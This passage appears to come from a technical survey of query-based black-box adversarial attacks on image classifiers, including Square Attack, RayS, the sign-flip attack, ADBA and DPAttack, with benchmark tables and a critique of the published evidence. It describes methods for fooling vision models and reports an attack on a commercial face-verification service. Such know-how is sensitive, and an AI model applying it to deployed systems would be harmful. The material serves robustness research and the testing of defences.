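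The stripes mainly help with easy images, because a good first guess saves most of the queries on an image that is already nearly misclassified but few on one that needs hundreds. They lower the median number of queries from 26 to 11 but the average only from 91 to 73. With scattered pixels and independent signs, they lower the median from 132 to 48, while the average rises slightly from 393 to 401.

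In the comparison with rectangles, the difference between 93 and 73 queries reflects size as well as shape. Each rectangle's sides are the square's side multiplied by two independent random numbers. This keeps the expected area the same, but about 72 per cent of the rectangles are smaller than the square they replace.

Over ten runs with different random seeds, the full attack averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2, so chance explains little of the larger differences. The average stayed below 140 queries for values of p from 0.0125 to 0.4. The perturbation limit matters much more. At ε = 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, less than a third of the usual limit, the attack averaged 652 queries on ResNet-50.

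### Networks with masked gradients

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it should still work where gradient masking weakens PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that Andriushchenko, Hein and three others had broken in 2018. The first trains a network to give different images similar raw scores, and the second penalises large raw scores. The table gives accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Square Attack ran once per image, with up to 20,000 queries.

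| Defence and test | PGD, one run | PGD with restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

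PGD had 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Square Attack beat it on one of the four networks and came within six percentage points on the other three. SignHunter also compares scores at full-size perturbations, but on MNIST it did hardly better than a single PGD run, so avoiding small probes is not enough to overcome this kind of defence.

A defence that averages the network's predictions over random points around the image did even worse. With ε at 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, its accuracy under PGD was 88.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 76.1 per cent on ImageNet, but under Square Attack it was 15.8 and 0.4 per cent.

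### Robust MNIST networks after 50 restarts

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on adversarially trained MNIST networks 50 times per image, with up to 20,000 queries per run, and counted a success if any run worked. At ε = 0.3, the network from Mądry's group kept an accuracy of 88.25 per cent, just above the 88.13 per cent it kept under the best white-box attack. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, to 92.58 per cent, lower than the 93.33 per cent under the previous best white-box attack.

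These results make Square Attack useful for testing defences, and Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack. The results are weaker evidence of query efficiency, since 50 runs can take a million queries per image. SignHunter left 91.47 per cent accuracy on the network of Mądry's group with a budget of 5,000 queries, so the gap of 3.2 points partly reflects Square Attack's use of up to 200 times as many. A single run of Square Attack left 87.0 per cent accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images, averaging 299 queries per success. That suggests the restarts don't fully explain the gap, but the sample may have been easier to attack than the full test set.

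### A learned schedule

The ablation did not test whether the squares shrink at the right speed. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed schedule with a small neural network that sets the square size from the share of the query budget already used and how often recent squares have lowered the margin. The network shrinks the squares more slowly if many large ones still succeed. Another small network chooses the colour of each square based on each colour's recent success.

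Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to which they had full access. They then used the networks unchanged to attack other classifiers, which requires only those classifiers' scores. They compared the result with two hand-designed schedules: the original, compressed to fit each query budget, and AutoAttack's, which starts at p = 0.8 and keeps the squares large for longer.

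On 16 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the learned version lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 points more than the better hand-made schedule after 500 queries. The gain fell to 3.9 points after 1,000 queries, 1.6 after 2,500 and 0.4 after 5,000. The learned version therefore finds the same vulnerable images sooner, but few additional ones with a large budget.

Most of the gain comes from learning the size of the squares. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, learned sizes alone reduced accuracy after 500 queries from 80.6 to 76.9 per cent, and learned colours added nothing. After 2,500 queries, learned colours helped by 0.8 points. In an example on another classifier, the colour network chose black and white about 18 per cent of the time each, compared with 12.5 per cent under uniform choice. Both colours change all three channels in the same direction. A mild preference for the same sign across channels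 may therefore help, even though forcing the signs to be equal nearly doubled the query count in the ablation.

On a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε at 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy after 500 queries was 59.8 per cent with the original schedule starting at p = 0.05, 54.6 per cent with AutoAttack's larger squares, and 52.5 per cent with the learned version. A better fixed schedule therefore gave about 70 per cent of the total gain without any learning.

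The learned version improved most on the original in targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries, it succeeded on 64 per cent of the images that the network had initially classified correctly, compared with 19 per cent for the original. But the original started from p = 0.01, which Andriushchenko's group had used with a budget of 100,000 queries, so it may have been a weak baseline for such a short attack.

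### Regions that follow the image

*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces squares with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The attacker computes them from the original image without queries. The attack flips the sign of the perturbation over the whole image, then over up to 4 regions in each colour channel, then up to 16, 64 and so on. It tries the regions of each level in random order and keeps a flip unless the loss falls. Its structure is closer to SignHunter's than to Square Attack's, because it divides the image into progressively smaller regions and flips each region once per level. A budget of 1,000 queries is almost enough to finish the level with 256 regions per channel, or 768 signs.

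Oe and colleagues first ran the same search with differently shaped regions on a robust ResNet-18. Compact regions with little variation in colour gave the highest success rates. They then compared the full attack with Parsimonious, Square Attack, SignHunter and a faster version of SignHunter on 19 ImageNet networks, all but one defended, using 5,000 images and an ε of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

On average, Superpixel Attack beat the best rival on each network by 1.65 points after 100 queries and 2.10 points after 1,000. It led on all 19 networks after 1,000 queries. After 100, it lost only on the undefended ResNet-50, where it scored 47.5 per cent to SignHunter's 50.1 per cent. Each attack ran with a single random seed, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be luck.

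The published success rates also count images that the network misclassified before the attack, which makes the differences between attacks look smaller. On the ResNet-18, for example, Superpixel Attack scored 62.0 per cent and Square Attack 58.7 per cent after 1,000 queries. The network correctly classified only 52.5 per cent of the images in Yatsura and colleagues' sample. If its accuracy was the same on the 5,000 images here, the success rates on initially correct images would be about 28 per cent for Superpixel Attack and 21 per cent for Square Attack.

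Of the 19 defended networks, the older attack SignHunter did best on every one after 100 queries, and Parsimonious, also older, beat Square Attack on 16 after 1,000. A badly chosen schedule is probably not the reason, because Square Attack left the ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 41.3 per cent, about the same as the 41.7 per cent that Yatsura and colleagues measured for their learned version on other images. Square Attack's large lead on ordinary ImageNet networks may therefore not carry over to robust ones at small query budgets.

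### A like-for-like test from 2026

Two score-based attacks from 2026 build on Square Attack or are compared with it, but only one allows a direct comparison. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Square Attack and five other searches to alter the internal representation of an image generator. It limits each change to that representation but not the resulting change to the pixels, so its success rates don't show how well the attack works under an l-infinity limit.

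*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) provides the direct comparison. Its attack, RIBA, trains a small neural network as it runs to predict how well a perturbation will work. It also keeps a mean and a spread for each value of the perturbation. After each query, it updates the predictor 40 times and the means and spreads 120 times without further queries. A smooth function keeps every change strictly below ε, so RIBA searches the interior of the l-infinity ball.

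| Test | Square Attack: success rate, average, median | RIBA: success rate, average, median |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 | 100%, 147, 67 | 100%, 107, 50 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3, ε = 0.05 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.2%, 239, 66 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, ε = 0.05 | 99.9%, 204, 102 | 100%, 311, 79 |

On CIFAR-10, RIBA used an average of 27 per cent fewer queries than Square Attack, but Krone and colleagues had tuned it on the same ResNet-18, while Square Attack ran with its suggested settings. On ImageNet, where they kept nearly all of those settings, Square Attack needed fewer queries on average. RIBA did better on the hardest 5 per cent of images for Inception v3, averaging 2,069 queries to Square Attack's 2,779.

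ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches instead of sliding filters over it in every layer. Krone and colleagues infer from the medians that the stripes, designed for convolutional networks, suit transformers poorly. This is plausible, since Square Attack's median was more than three times as high on ViT-B/16 as on Inception v3. But its average was slightly lower, so the later squares seem to work about as well on the transformer. Running Square Attack on both networks with a random start instead of stripes would show how much of the difference the stripes cause.

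## Sign search with labels only: RayS and the sign-flip attack

Square Attack keeps a new square if the margin falls from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the prediction is still correct. A label-only attacker can't see that improvement. If it queries only corners of the l-infinity ball, every query returns the same label until one changes the prediction, so the attacker can't tell which corners are closer to succeeding.

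### A distance in place of a score

The attacker can get a gradual signal by measuring how far they must go in a given direction before the label changes. This is the boundary distance,

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 for which the classifier mislabels x + r·d.

Here d stands for a direction, not the number of pixel values. If the largest entry of d has size 1, g(d) is the largest change to any pixel value, and the attack succeeds when g(d) is at most ε. The attacker measures g(d) by binary search, starting from a distance at which the label is wrong. They query the midpoint of the range, keep the half that contains the change of label, and repeat. Ten queries locate a boundary between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, because ten halvings divide the range into 1,024 parts.

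The distance at which the label changes tells an attacker more than the label alone, as the earlier two-pixel margin, 0.05 − 0.8a + 0.6b, illustrates. In the direction (+1, −1) the margin is 0.05 − 1.4r, so the label changes at r = 0.036. In the direction (+1, +1) it changes at 0.25, and in the other two directions it never does. With ε at 0.05, labels at the corners would show one success and three identical failures. The distances also show that (+1, +1) is better than the other two failures, so an attacker who starts there has a reason to keep a's sign at +1.

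The adversarial example at the boundary is (0.036, −0.036). It lies strictly inside the ball, in the direction of a corner. The corner is also adversarial here, but that isn't always so. After catastrophic overfitting, a network can be easier to fool partway to a corner than at the corner, and a search along rays can find such points. The search would still miss the disc in the earlier example, because no line from the original image to a corner touches that disc.

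### Continuous directions: HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT

Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, starts from a misclassified image and takes random steps along the boundary towards the original. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use queries near the boundary to estimate a gradient instead. The attacker first mixes random noise into the original image until the label changes. Each round then has three steps:

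1. Clip the perturbation to a smaller limit, using binary search to find roughly the smallest limit at which the label is still wrong.
2. Query B images a tiny random step from this point, and use their labels to estimate the direction of the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by the same amount along the sign of the estimate, halving the step until the label is wrong.

The gradient estimate is

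ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x′ + δu_b) u_b,

where each u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is small, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for a right one. A single label is informative here because about half of the probes fall on each side of the boundary. The full method also subtracts the average of φ from each answer, which reduces the noise when the probes fall unevenly.

B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so 10,000 queries allow only about 25 rounds. On 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, the median l-infinity distance fell from 0.057 after 1,000 queries to 0.017 after 5,000. Boundary Attack's median was still 0.234 after 5,000 queries.

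A related approach minimises g(d) over all directions. An earlier attack, OPT, estimated the slope of g by measuring it for pairs of nearby directions, and each measurement took tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) needs only one query to tell whether a nearby direction is better. It moves the old distance g(d) in the new direction and checks the label there. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction than in the old one, and if it is right, the boundary is further away. Sign-OPT combines 200 of these answers into a gradient estimate, updates the direction, and measures g again.

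On a ResNet-50, Sign-OPT needed fewer than 30,000 queries to reach a median Euclidean distance below 3.0, while the earlier attacks needed more than 200,000. It has done much worse under an l-infinity limit, which it was not designed for.

The latest work on continuous directions also focuses on Euclidean distance. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to Sign-OPT. The resulting attack, ARS-OPT, estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current direction. After 10,000 queries on a Swin Transformer, an image network, ARS-OPT's mean distance was 7.21, compared with 9.90 for Sign-OPT. On Inception v4 it did slightly worse than Sign-OPT, at 9.30 against 8.79.

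A version of ARS-OPT that draws its random directions from a coarser grid of 56 by 56 pixels reached 3.92 on Inception v4. On that network, reducing the number of values to search helped far more than momentum did. These results don't show how ARS-OPT would perform under an l-infinity limit, and the baselines did not include RayS.

### RayS: one query to reject a direction

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops gradient estimation and considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. Chen and Gu base this restriction on the argument that a linear loss is largest at a corner of the l-infinity ball, and on Moon and colleagues' finding that PGD mostly ends at corners.

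RayS starts from the all-plus vector, with the best distance set to infinity. It flips ever smaller blocks of signs, in the same order as SignHunter. For each new direction, the attacker makes one query at the best distance found so far. If the model still gives the right label, the attacker rejects the direction. Otherwise, the boundary is closer in this direction than in the best one so far, and the attacker runs a binary search to find the new best distance.

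In the four-value example from SignHunter, the gradient of the loss is (4, −1, −3, −2). Suppose the margin at distance r is 0.48 minus r times the slope, ε is 0.05, and the attacker locates each boundary to within 0.001.

| Signs tried | Slope | Distance of the check | Label there | Boundary distance | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − − − − | 2 | 1 | Wrong | 0.240 | 11 |
| + + − − | 8 | 0.240 | Wrong | 0.060 | 9 |
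| + + + + | −2 | 0.060 | Right | Not measured | 1 |
| − + − − | 0 | 0.060 | Right | Not measured | 1 |
| + − − − | 10 | 0.060 | Wrong | 0.048 | 7 |

The attack succeeds after 29 queries, while a full binary search in all five directions would take 50. The later searches are also shorter, because they cover only the range below the best distance. The difference grows as helpful flips become rarer. If one flip in ten helps, testing 100 flips takes at most 200 queries instead of 1,000.

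Sign-OPT makes a similar check but uses the answers to estimate a gradient, whereas RayS keeps or rejects each direction. Other attacks go further and avoid most of the binary searches.

The check can reject a good direction if the label changes more than once along the ray. Suppose the best distance is 0.060 and a new direction produces adversarial examples only at distances between 0.020 and 0.030. The model still labels the point at 0.060 correctly, so the attacker rejects a direction that would have succeeded. Cheng and colleagues note that binary search is reliable only in a small region, and that measuring g in general also requires a finer scan along the ray.

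Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, RayS ends at a direction that no single sign flip can improve. Flipping two signs together might still improve it. On CIFAR-10, checking every one-sign flip alone takes 3,072 queries.

RayS searches by flipping signs, but the distances it queries are rarely exactly ε, so it is not a vertex-restricted search. Xu and colleagues point out that it works only for untargeted attacks. Its first queries turn pixels fully black or white, which will usually change the label but is unlikely to produce one particular class out of a thousand.

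### The random sign-flip attack

Weilun Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, replace the ordered search with random flips and do not measure g(d) after the start. The attacker takes an image of another class, or of the target class in a targeted attack, and moves it towards the original by binary search. They then repeat two steps, each with one query:

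1. Shrink the perturbation. Add +α or −α at random to every entry, then clip all entries to a limit that is smaller than the current largest entry by α.
2. Reverse the signs of a few randomly chosen entries, initially about 0.1 per cent of them.

The attacker keeps each change only if the image is still adversarial, and stops when the largest entry of the perturbation is at most ε. On CIFAR-10, flipping 0.1 per cent of the signs means flipping about three. α starts at 0.004, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack raises α and the share of flipped signs when more than 70 per cent of recent attempts succeed, and lowers them when fewer than 30 per cent do.

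Entries that have reached the current limit stay at the limit as it falls. If the limit is 0.100 and α is 0.004, an entry of +0.100 becomes either 0.104 or 0.096, and clipping brings both to the new limit of 0.096. Flipping the entry's sign doesn't change its size. An entry of +0.050 becomes 0.054 or 0.046, which is still inside the limit. More entries reach the limit as it falls, but some may still be smaller when the attack ends. The search therefore flips signs but isn't restricted to the vertices of the l-infinity ball.

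The flips are essential to the attack. Removing them cut the success rate from 95.4 to 9.1 per cent in the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, and from 99.4 to 0.2 per cent in the targeted one. Shrinking the perturbation moves the image back towards its original class, so without flips the attacker soon reaches a point where any further shrinking restores the correct label.

It is less clear why random flips work so well. Weilun Chen and colleagues suggest that many different sign vectors are adversarial, so one is usually near the current perturbation. They generated 100 targeted PGD perturbations for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. For 87.8 per cent of the images, no two perturbations agreed on more than about 55 per cent of their signs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This supports the claim that successful sign vectors are diverse.

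They also show that the perturbation increasingly agrees with a strong adversarial example as the attack proceeds. This is weaker evidence, because they made that example by running PGD from the attack's final perturbation, and even a random walk becomes more similar to its end point as it nears it.

*RobustBlack* (2024) lists two weaknesses of the sign-flip attack: it depends on a good starting image, and its random flips may be less efficient than a more directed search. In a targeted test on ImageNet, the classifier kept the target label after only 24.2 per cent of the flips, and the attacker rejected the rest.

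### How both attacks compare with HopSkipJump

Both papers use HopSkipJump as a baseline. The first three rows come from the RayS paper and the last three from the sign-flip paper. All the tests are untargeted.

| Test | Query budget | HopSkipJump: success rate, average, median | Sign-based attack: success rate, average, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer network, ε = 0.031 | 10,000 | 99.7%, 1,022, 714 | RayS: 99.8%, 793, 344 |
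| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 | 10,000 | 19.9%, 750, 183 | RayS: 99.8%, 574, 296 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3, ε = 0.05 | 10,000 | 23.7%, 652, 362 | RayS: 98.9%, 748, 370 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ε = 0.031 | 2,000 | 87.1%, 680, 503 | Sign-flip: 95.4%, 409, 282 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ε = 0.031 | 20,000 | 96.1%, 4,370, 2,883 | Sign-flip: 98.2%, 2,712, 1,288 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3, ε = 0.031 | 20,000 | 19.4%, 5,401, 2,538 | Sign-flip: 92.1%, 4,501, 2,602 |

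On CIFAR-10, RayS and HopSkipJump succeeded on almost the same share of images, but RayS used 22 per cent fewer queries on average and about half as many at the median. The sign-flip attack used 40 per cent fewer queries than HopSkipJump on average and succeeded on more images. Sign-OPT succeeded on only 60.1 per cent of the images in the RayS test and 19.7 per cent in the sign-flip test.

The two ResNet-50 results for HopSkipJump are hard to reconcile. Chen and Gu report a success rate of 19.9 per cent, while Weilun Chen and colleagues report 96.1 per cent at a smaller ε. The second test's larger query budget doesn't explain the difference, because half of its successes took no more than 2,883 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also measured a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, which implies a success rate of at least 50 per cent at ε = 0.05. HopSkipJump therefore probably ran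 badly in the RayS test, which may account for most of RayS's 80-point lead on this network.

On Inception v3, however, both papers found success rates of about 20 per cent for HopSkipJump. Numerical precision is one possible cause. By the published formula, a probe on an image 299 pixels wide changes a typical pixel value by less than a billionth when the largest change is 0.1. Single-precision arithmetic would round most of these changes away. But the changes are almost as small on ResNet-50, so precision can explain the pattern only if the implementations differed.

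Defences that round pixel values give clearer evidence that tiny probes are fragile. Against a defence that reduces the number of colour levels, HopSkipJump succeeded on 8.4 per cent of images and the sign-flip attack on 91.2 per cent. Against thermometer encoding, which also replaces pixel values with coarse levels, the rates were 13.1 and 92.3 per cent. Full-size sign flips, like those in the corner attacks, are usually too large for rounding to remove.

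Weilun Chen and colleagues also attacked a commercial face-verification service from Tencent, using ε = 0.062 and at most 5,000 queries per pair of photographs. The sign-flip attack succeeded on nine of ten pairs and HopSkipJump on two. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the attack clearly works outside research classifiers.

In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with a budget of 100,000 queries, the sign-flip attack succeeded on 99.3 per cent of images and averaged 22,538 queries. HopSkipJump succeeded on 84.5 per cent and averaged 44,188. Neither paper compares RayS with the sign-flip attack, and the papers' networks and query budgets differ too much for their results to show which attack is better.

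### Labels as a check on claimed robustness

Chen and Gu also used RayS to test five defended CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 images, ε = 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. The table gives accuracy under attack. The two white-box attacks took 100 steps, one using cross-entropy loss and the other margin loss.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | RayS |
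|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 76.8% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 71.6% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 70.0% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 46.9% |

RayS is slightly weaker than PGD on the two established defences, which is still a strong result for an attack that uses only labels. On the three newer defences, it lowers accuracy by 10 to 22 percentage points more than the best other attack. All three looked more robust than ordinary adversarial training under cross-entropy PGD, but are less robust under RayS.

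The sign-flip attack supports the RayS result for feature scattering. It succeeded on 52.3 per cent of images, compared with 23.2 per cent for PGD. The model's accuracy of 44.5 per cent under RayS corresponds to a success rate of 51.3 per cent, so two quite different label-only attacks gave nearly the same success rate.

Chen and Gu argue that the other attacks did worse because the scores they rely on are misleading. Bad gradients alone can't explain the results, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients. Two images can have the same cross-entropy loss even though one has a much stronger rival class and is therefore closer to being misclassified. The margin loss would distinguish them, but it may also be a poor guide to the distance to the decision boundary. RayS ignores the scores and compares these distances directly.

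Another possible explanation is that RayS searches inside the ball, while Square Attack queries only its corners. If these defences protect against full-size perturbations better than smaller ones, RayS would have an advantage even if the scores were reliable. To test this, an experimenter could scale each successful RayS perturbation up to the full ε and query the classifier again. If the classifier often went back to the correct label, the corner restriction would account for part of Square Attack's failure.

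RayS also gives a distance for every image, including those it can't attack within ε. The average distance was 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES, but only 0.029 to 0.031 for the three newer defences. These figures are upper limits on the true average distance to the boundary, since for any image the boundary may be closer in a direction RayS didn't find.

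## Comparing directions without measuring them: ADBA, DPAttack and GuidedRay

RayS rejects a poor direction with one query, but it runs a binary search to find where the label changes whenever a direction beats the best one so far. Later label-only attacks keep RayS's sign directions and try to use fewer queries in other ways. ADBA compares pairs of directions without measuring either boundary distance, DPAttack adds a better starting direction, and GuidedRay searches for directions that lead to one particular class.

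### ADBA: two directions at one radius

To choose between two directions, an attacker only needs to know which one changes the label at a shorter distance. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) therefore queries both directions at the same distance r from the original image. If the label changes in only one of them, the decision boundary is at most r away in that direction and more than r away in the other.

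Suppose the boundary distances along two directions are 0.08 and 0.05, and the attacker queries both directions at 0.065. The label stays correct in the first direction and changes in the second, so the attacker learns from two queries that the second is better. Two binary searches between 0 and 1, each accurate to 0.001, would take twenty queries.

RayS would need fewer than twenty queries, because it searches only below the best distance found so far. If that distance is 0.089, RayS takes 9 queries when it tries the better direction first and 16 when it tries the worse one first. It has then measured the boundary distance as 0.050, while ADBA has only an upper bound of 0.065. With ε at 0.055, RayS would stop there, having succeeded. ADBA would keep searching, because it stops only when its recorded radius falls to ε. One more query at ε would have shown that the attack had already succeeded.

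ADBA starts from the all-plus direction with a recorded radius of 1. In each round, the attacker takes two neighbouring blocks of signs, flips one block to make the first candidate and the other to make the second, and queries both at the recorded radius:

1. If neither changes the label, the attacker keeps the old direction.
2. If only one does, it becomes the new direction and the radius stays the same.
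3. If both do, the attacker lowers the radius and queries both again. If both then fail, the attacker raises the radius part of the way back, and continues until only one direction succeeds.

The second rule can replace a good direction with a worse one. If the recorded radius is 0.065 and the old direction's true boundary is at 0.050, a new direction with a boundary at 0.062 still replaces it. Wang and colleagues accept this because, in their preliminary tests, also comparing the old direction doubled the queries with little improvement. The comparison can also select the wrong direction if the label changes more than once along a ray. RayS has the same weakness.

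Like RayS, ADBA searches by flipping signs but is not restricted to corners. Wang and colleagues write that earlier work proved that the best perturbation is at a corner, but the disc example above shows that this claim is too strong.

### How ADBA chooses the radius

Wang and colleagues treat the two boundary distances as independent draws from one distribution. If a share a of that distribution lies below the radius, exactly one direction succeeds with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is highest when a is one half, so the best radius is the median. At the median, each comparison has an even chance of separating the directions, so the attacker needs two comparisons on average, or four queries.

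The basic version of the attack tests the midpoint of the remaining range. The refined version, ADBA-md, instead uses the median of a curve fitted to measured boundary distances. Most of the curve's weight lies near the recorded radius, and its median is about 73 per cent of that radius. In the example with a recorded radius of 0.089, both directions succeed at 0.089, and ADBA-md separates them at 0.065, after four queries in total. The basic version needs six queries because it tests 0.045, where both directions fail, before separating them at 0.067.

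Across six ImageNet networks, ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair and the basic version 4.3 to 4.8. ADBA-md's range is close to the predicted four, but this doesn't confirm the model, because the averages include pairs that the attacker rejected after two queries. ADBA-md needs slightly more rounds, since it lowers the radius by less each time, but overall it uses 6 to 20 per cent fewer queries than the basic version.

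The comparison with RayS used ε = 0.05, a budget of 10,000 queries and 1,000 images per network.

| Network | RayS: success rate, average, median | ADBA-md: success rate, average, median |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100%, 470, 295 | 100%, 198, 115 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.8%, 1,244, 721 | 99.5%, 686, 273 |
| Inception v3 | 98.8%, 672, 339 | 99.8%, 377, 148 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.8%, 670, 321 | 99.8%, 311, 132 |
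| ViT-B/32 (vision transformer) | 98.8%, 1,005, 414 | 99.7%, 629, 188 |

ADBA-md used 37 to 58 per cent fewer queries on average. The table omits the sixth network, DenseNet-161, because its published RayS figures are identical to HopSkipJump's figures for Inception v3, which looks like a copying error.

The ResNet-50 result also needs a second source, because RayS averaged 574 queries on that type of network in Chen and Gu's own test, fewer than ADBA-md needed here. A later test in the DPAttack paper supports ADBA. On 200 images and a ResNet-50, ADBA and RayS both succeeded every time within 5,000 queries, and ADBA averaged 249 queries to RayS's 522. DPAttack is a rival attack, so this test is unlikely to be biased in ADBA's favor, and the saving is probably real.

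### DPAttack: a smoother starting direction

ADBA and RayS begin by brightening every pixel. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes queries. Its attack, DPAttack, makes its first direction from the image, without querying the classifier.

The attacker divides the image into small square blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. For each pattern, the attacker measures how much its strength varies across the image and draws random noise with the same variance. The attacker then converts the noise back into pixels and keeps only the signs, which form the direction. Photographs vary most in their coarse patterns, so the signs form patches instead of changing from pixel to pixel.

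On a ResNet-50, the average boundary distance in this direction was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's starting point and 0.363 for Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to a match between the patterns that vary most in photographs and the patterns networks are most sensitive to. For brightness, they measured a correlation of 0.81 on ViT-B/32 but only 0.03 on ResNet-50, even though brightness is the channel that matters most. On ResNet-50, the patches themselves are a likelier explanation, because cruder patterns did nearly as well. The median distance was 0.069 for the new direction, 0.072 for alternating runs of plus and minus, and 0.083 for random coloured squares.

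The best block size depends on the network, so DPAttack compares directions with several block sizes at a common radius. If any succeed, the attacker discards the others and lowers the radius. If none succeeds, the attacker raises it. This takes about 15 queries on an ordinary network. The attacker then compares the winning direction with a second one made from coloured squares.

### Flipping runs instead of equal blocks

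RayS repeatedly halves the list of signs, which Liu and colleagues describe as a search over a dyadic tree. The resulting equal-sized blocks often cut across the patches of the new starting direction. DPAttack instead treats each run of neighbouring identical signs as one unit and builds its tree from these runs. An ImageNet image with about 150,000 pixel values has roughly 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the block size.

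Suppose eight pixel values start with signs (+, +, +, −, −, −, −, −) and every gradient entry is −1, so every sign should be minus. Flipping the first half corrects three signs but makes the fourth wrong, which raises the slope by 4. Flipping only the first run, the three plus signs, raises it by 6.

DPAttack compares candidates in pairs, much as ADBA does. But when only one candidate succeeds, DPAttack also compares it with an earlier successful candidate kept in memory, which reduces the risk of losing a good direction.

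The table gives success rates at ε = 0.05. The vision transformer is a large version of CLIP, a model that labels an image by matching it with text. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs for testing recognition in unfamiliar contexts.

| Test | Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
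| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ObjectNet, CLIP ViT-H/14 | 50 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| ObjectNet, CLIP ViT-H/14 | 1,000 | 25.0% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| ObjectNet, CLIP ViT-H/14 | 15,000 | 33.0% | 91.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

DPAttack's lead is largest at very small query budgets. It fooled ResNet-50 on 39.5 per cent of the images after 20 queries, most of which it uses to choose a block size, so nearly all of this early success comes from the starting direction. With 5,000 queries, every attack except HopSkipJump succeeds on every image, but DPAttack is faster, with a median of 39 queries to ADBA's 102. HopSkipJump's low success rates are weak evidence of its performance, since it did far better on a ResNet-50 in the sign-flip paper.

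Each success rate comes from 200 images, so a lead of four points is only eight images. In the CLIP results, RayS's success rate falls from 96.5 to 95.5 per cent when the budget rises from 30,000 to 40,000 queries. RayS involves no randomness, so a larger budget can't lower its success rate unless the images or settings also changed. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gaps of more than 30 points at 50 queries are far too large for these problems to explain.

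The new start and the new search depend on each other. On ViT-B/32, with 500 queries, ADBA's start and search succeeded on 75.5 per cent of the images. Changing only the start raised this to 77.0 per cent, and changing both raised it to 85.5. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, the new start alone lowered the rate from 45.0 to 37.0 per cent, while both changes together raised it to 50.5. A patchy start seems to help a longer search only if the later flips follow the patches.

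Gains on defended networks are generally small. With 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, RayS succeeded on 44.5 per cent of the images, ADBA on 45.0 and DPAttack on 48.5. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 20.5, 20.0 and 21.0 per cent.

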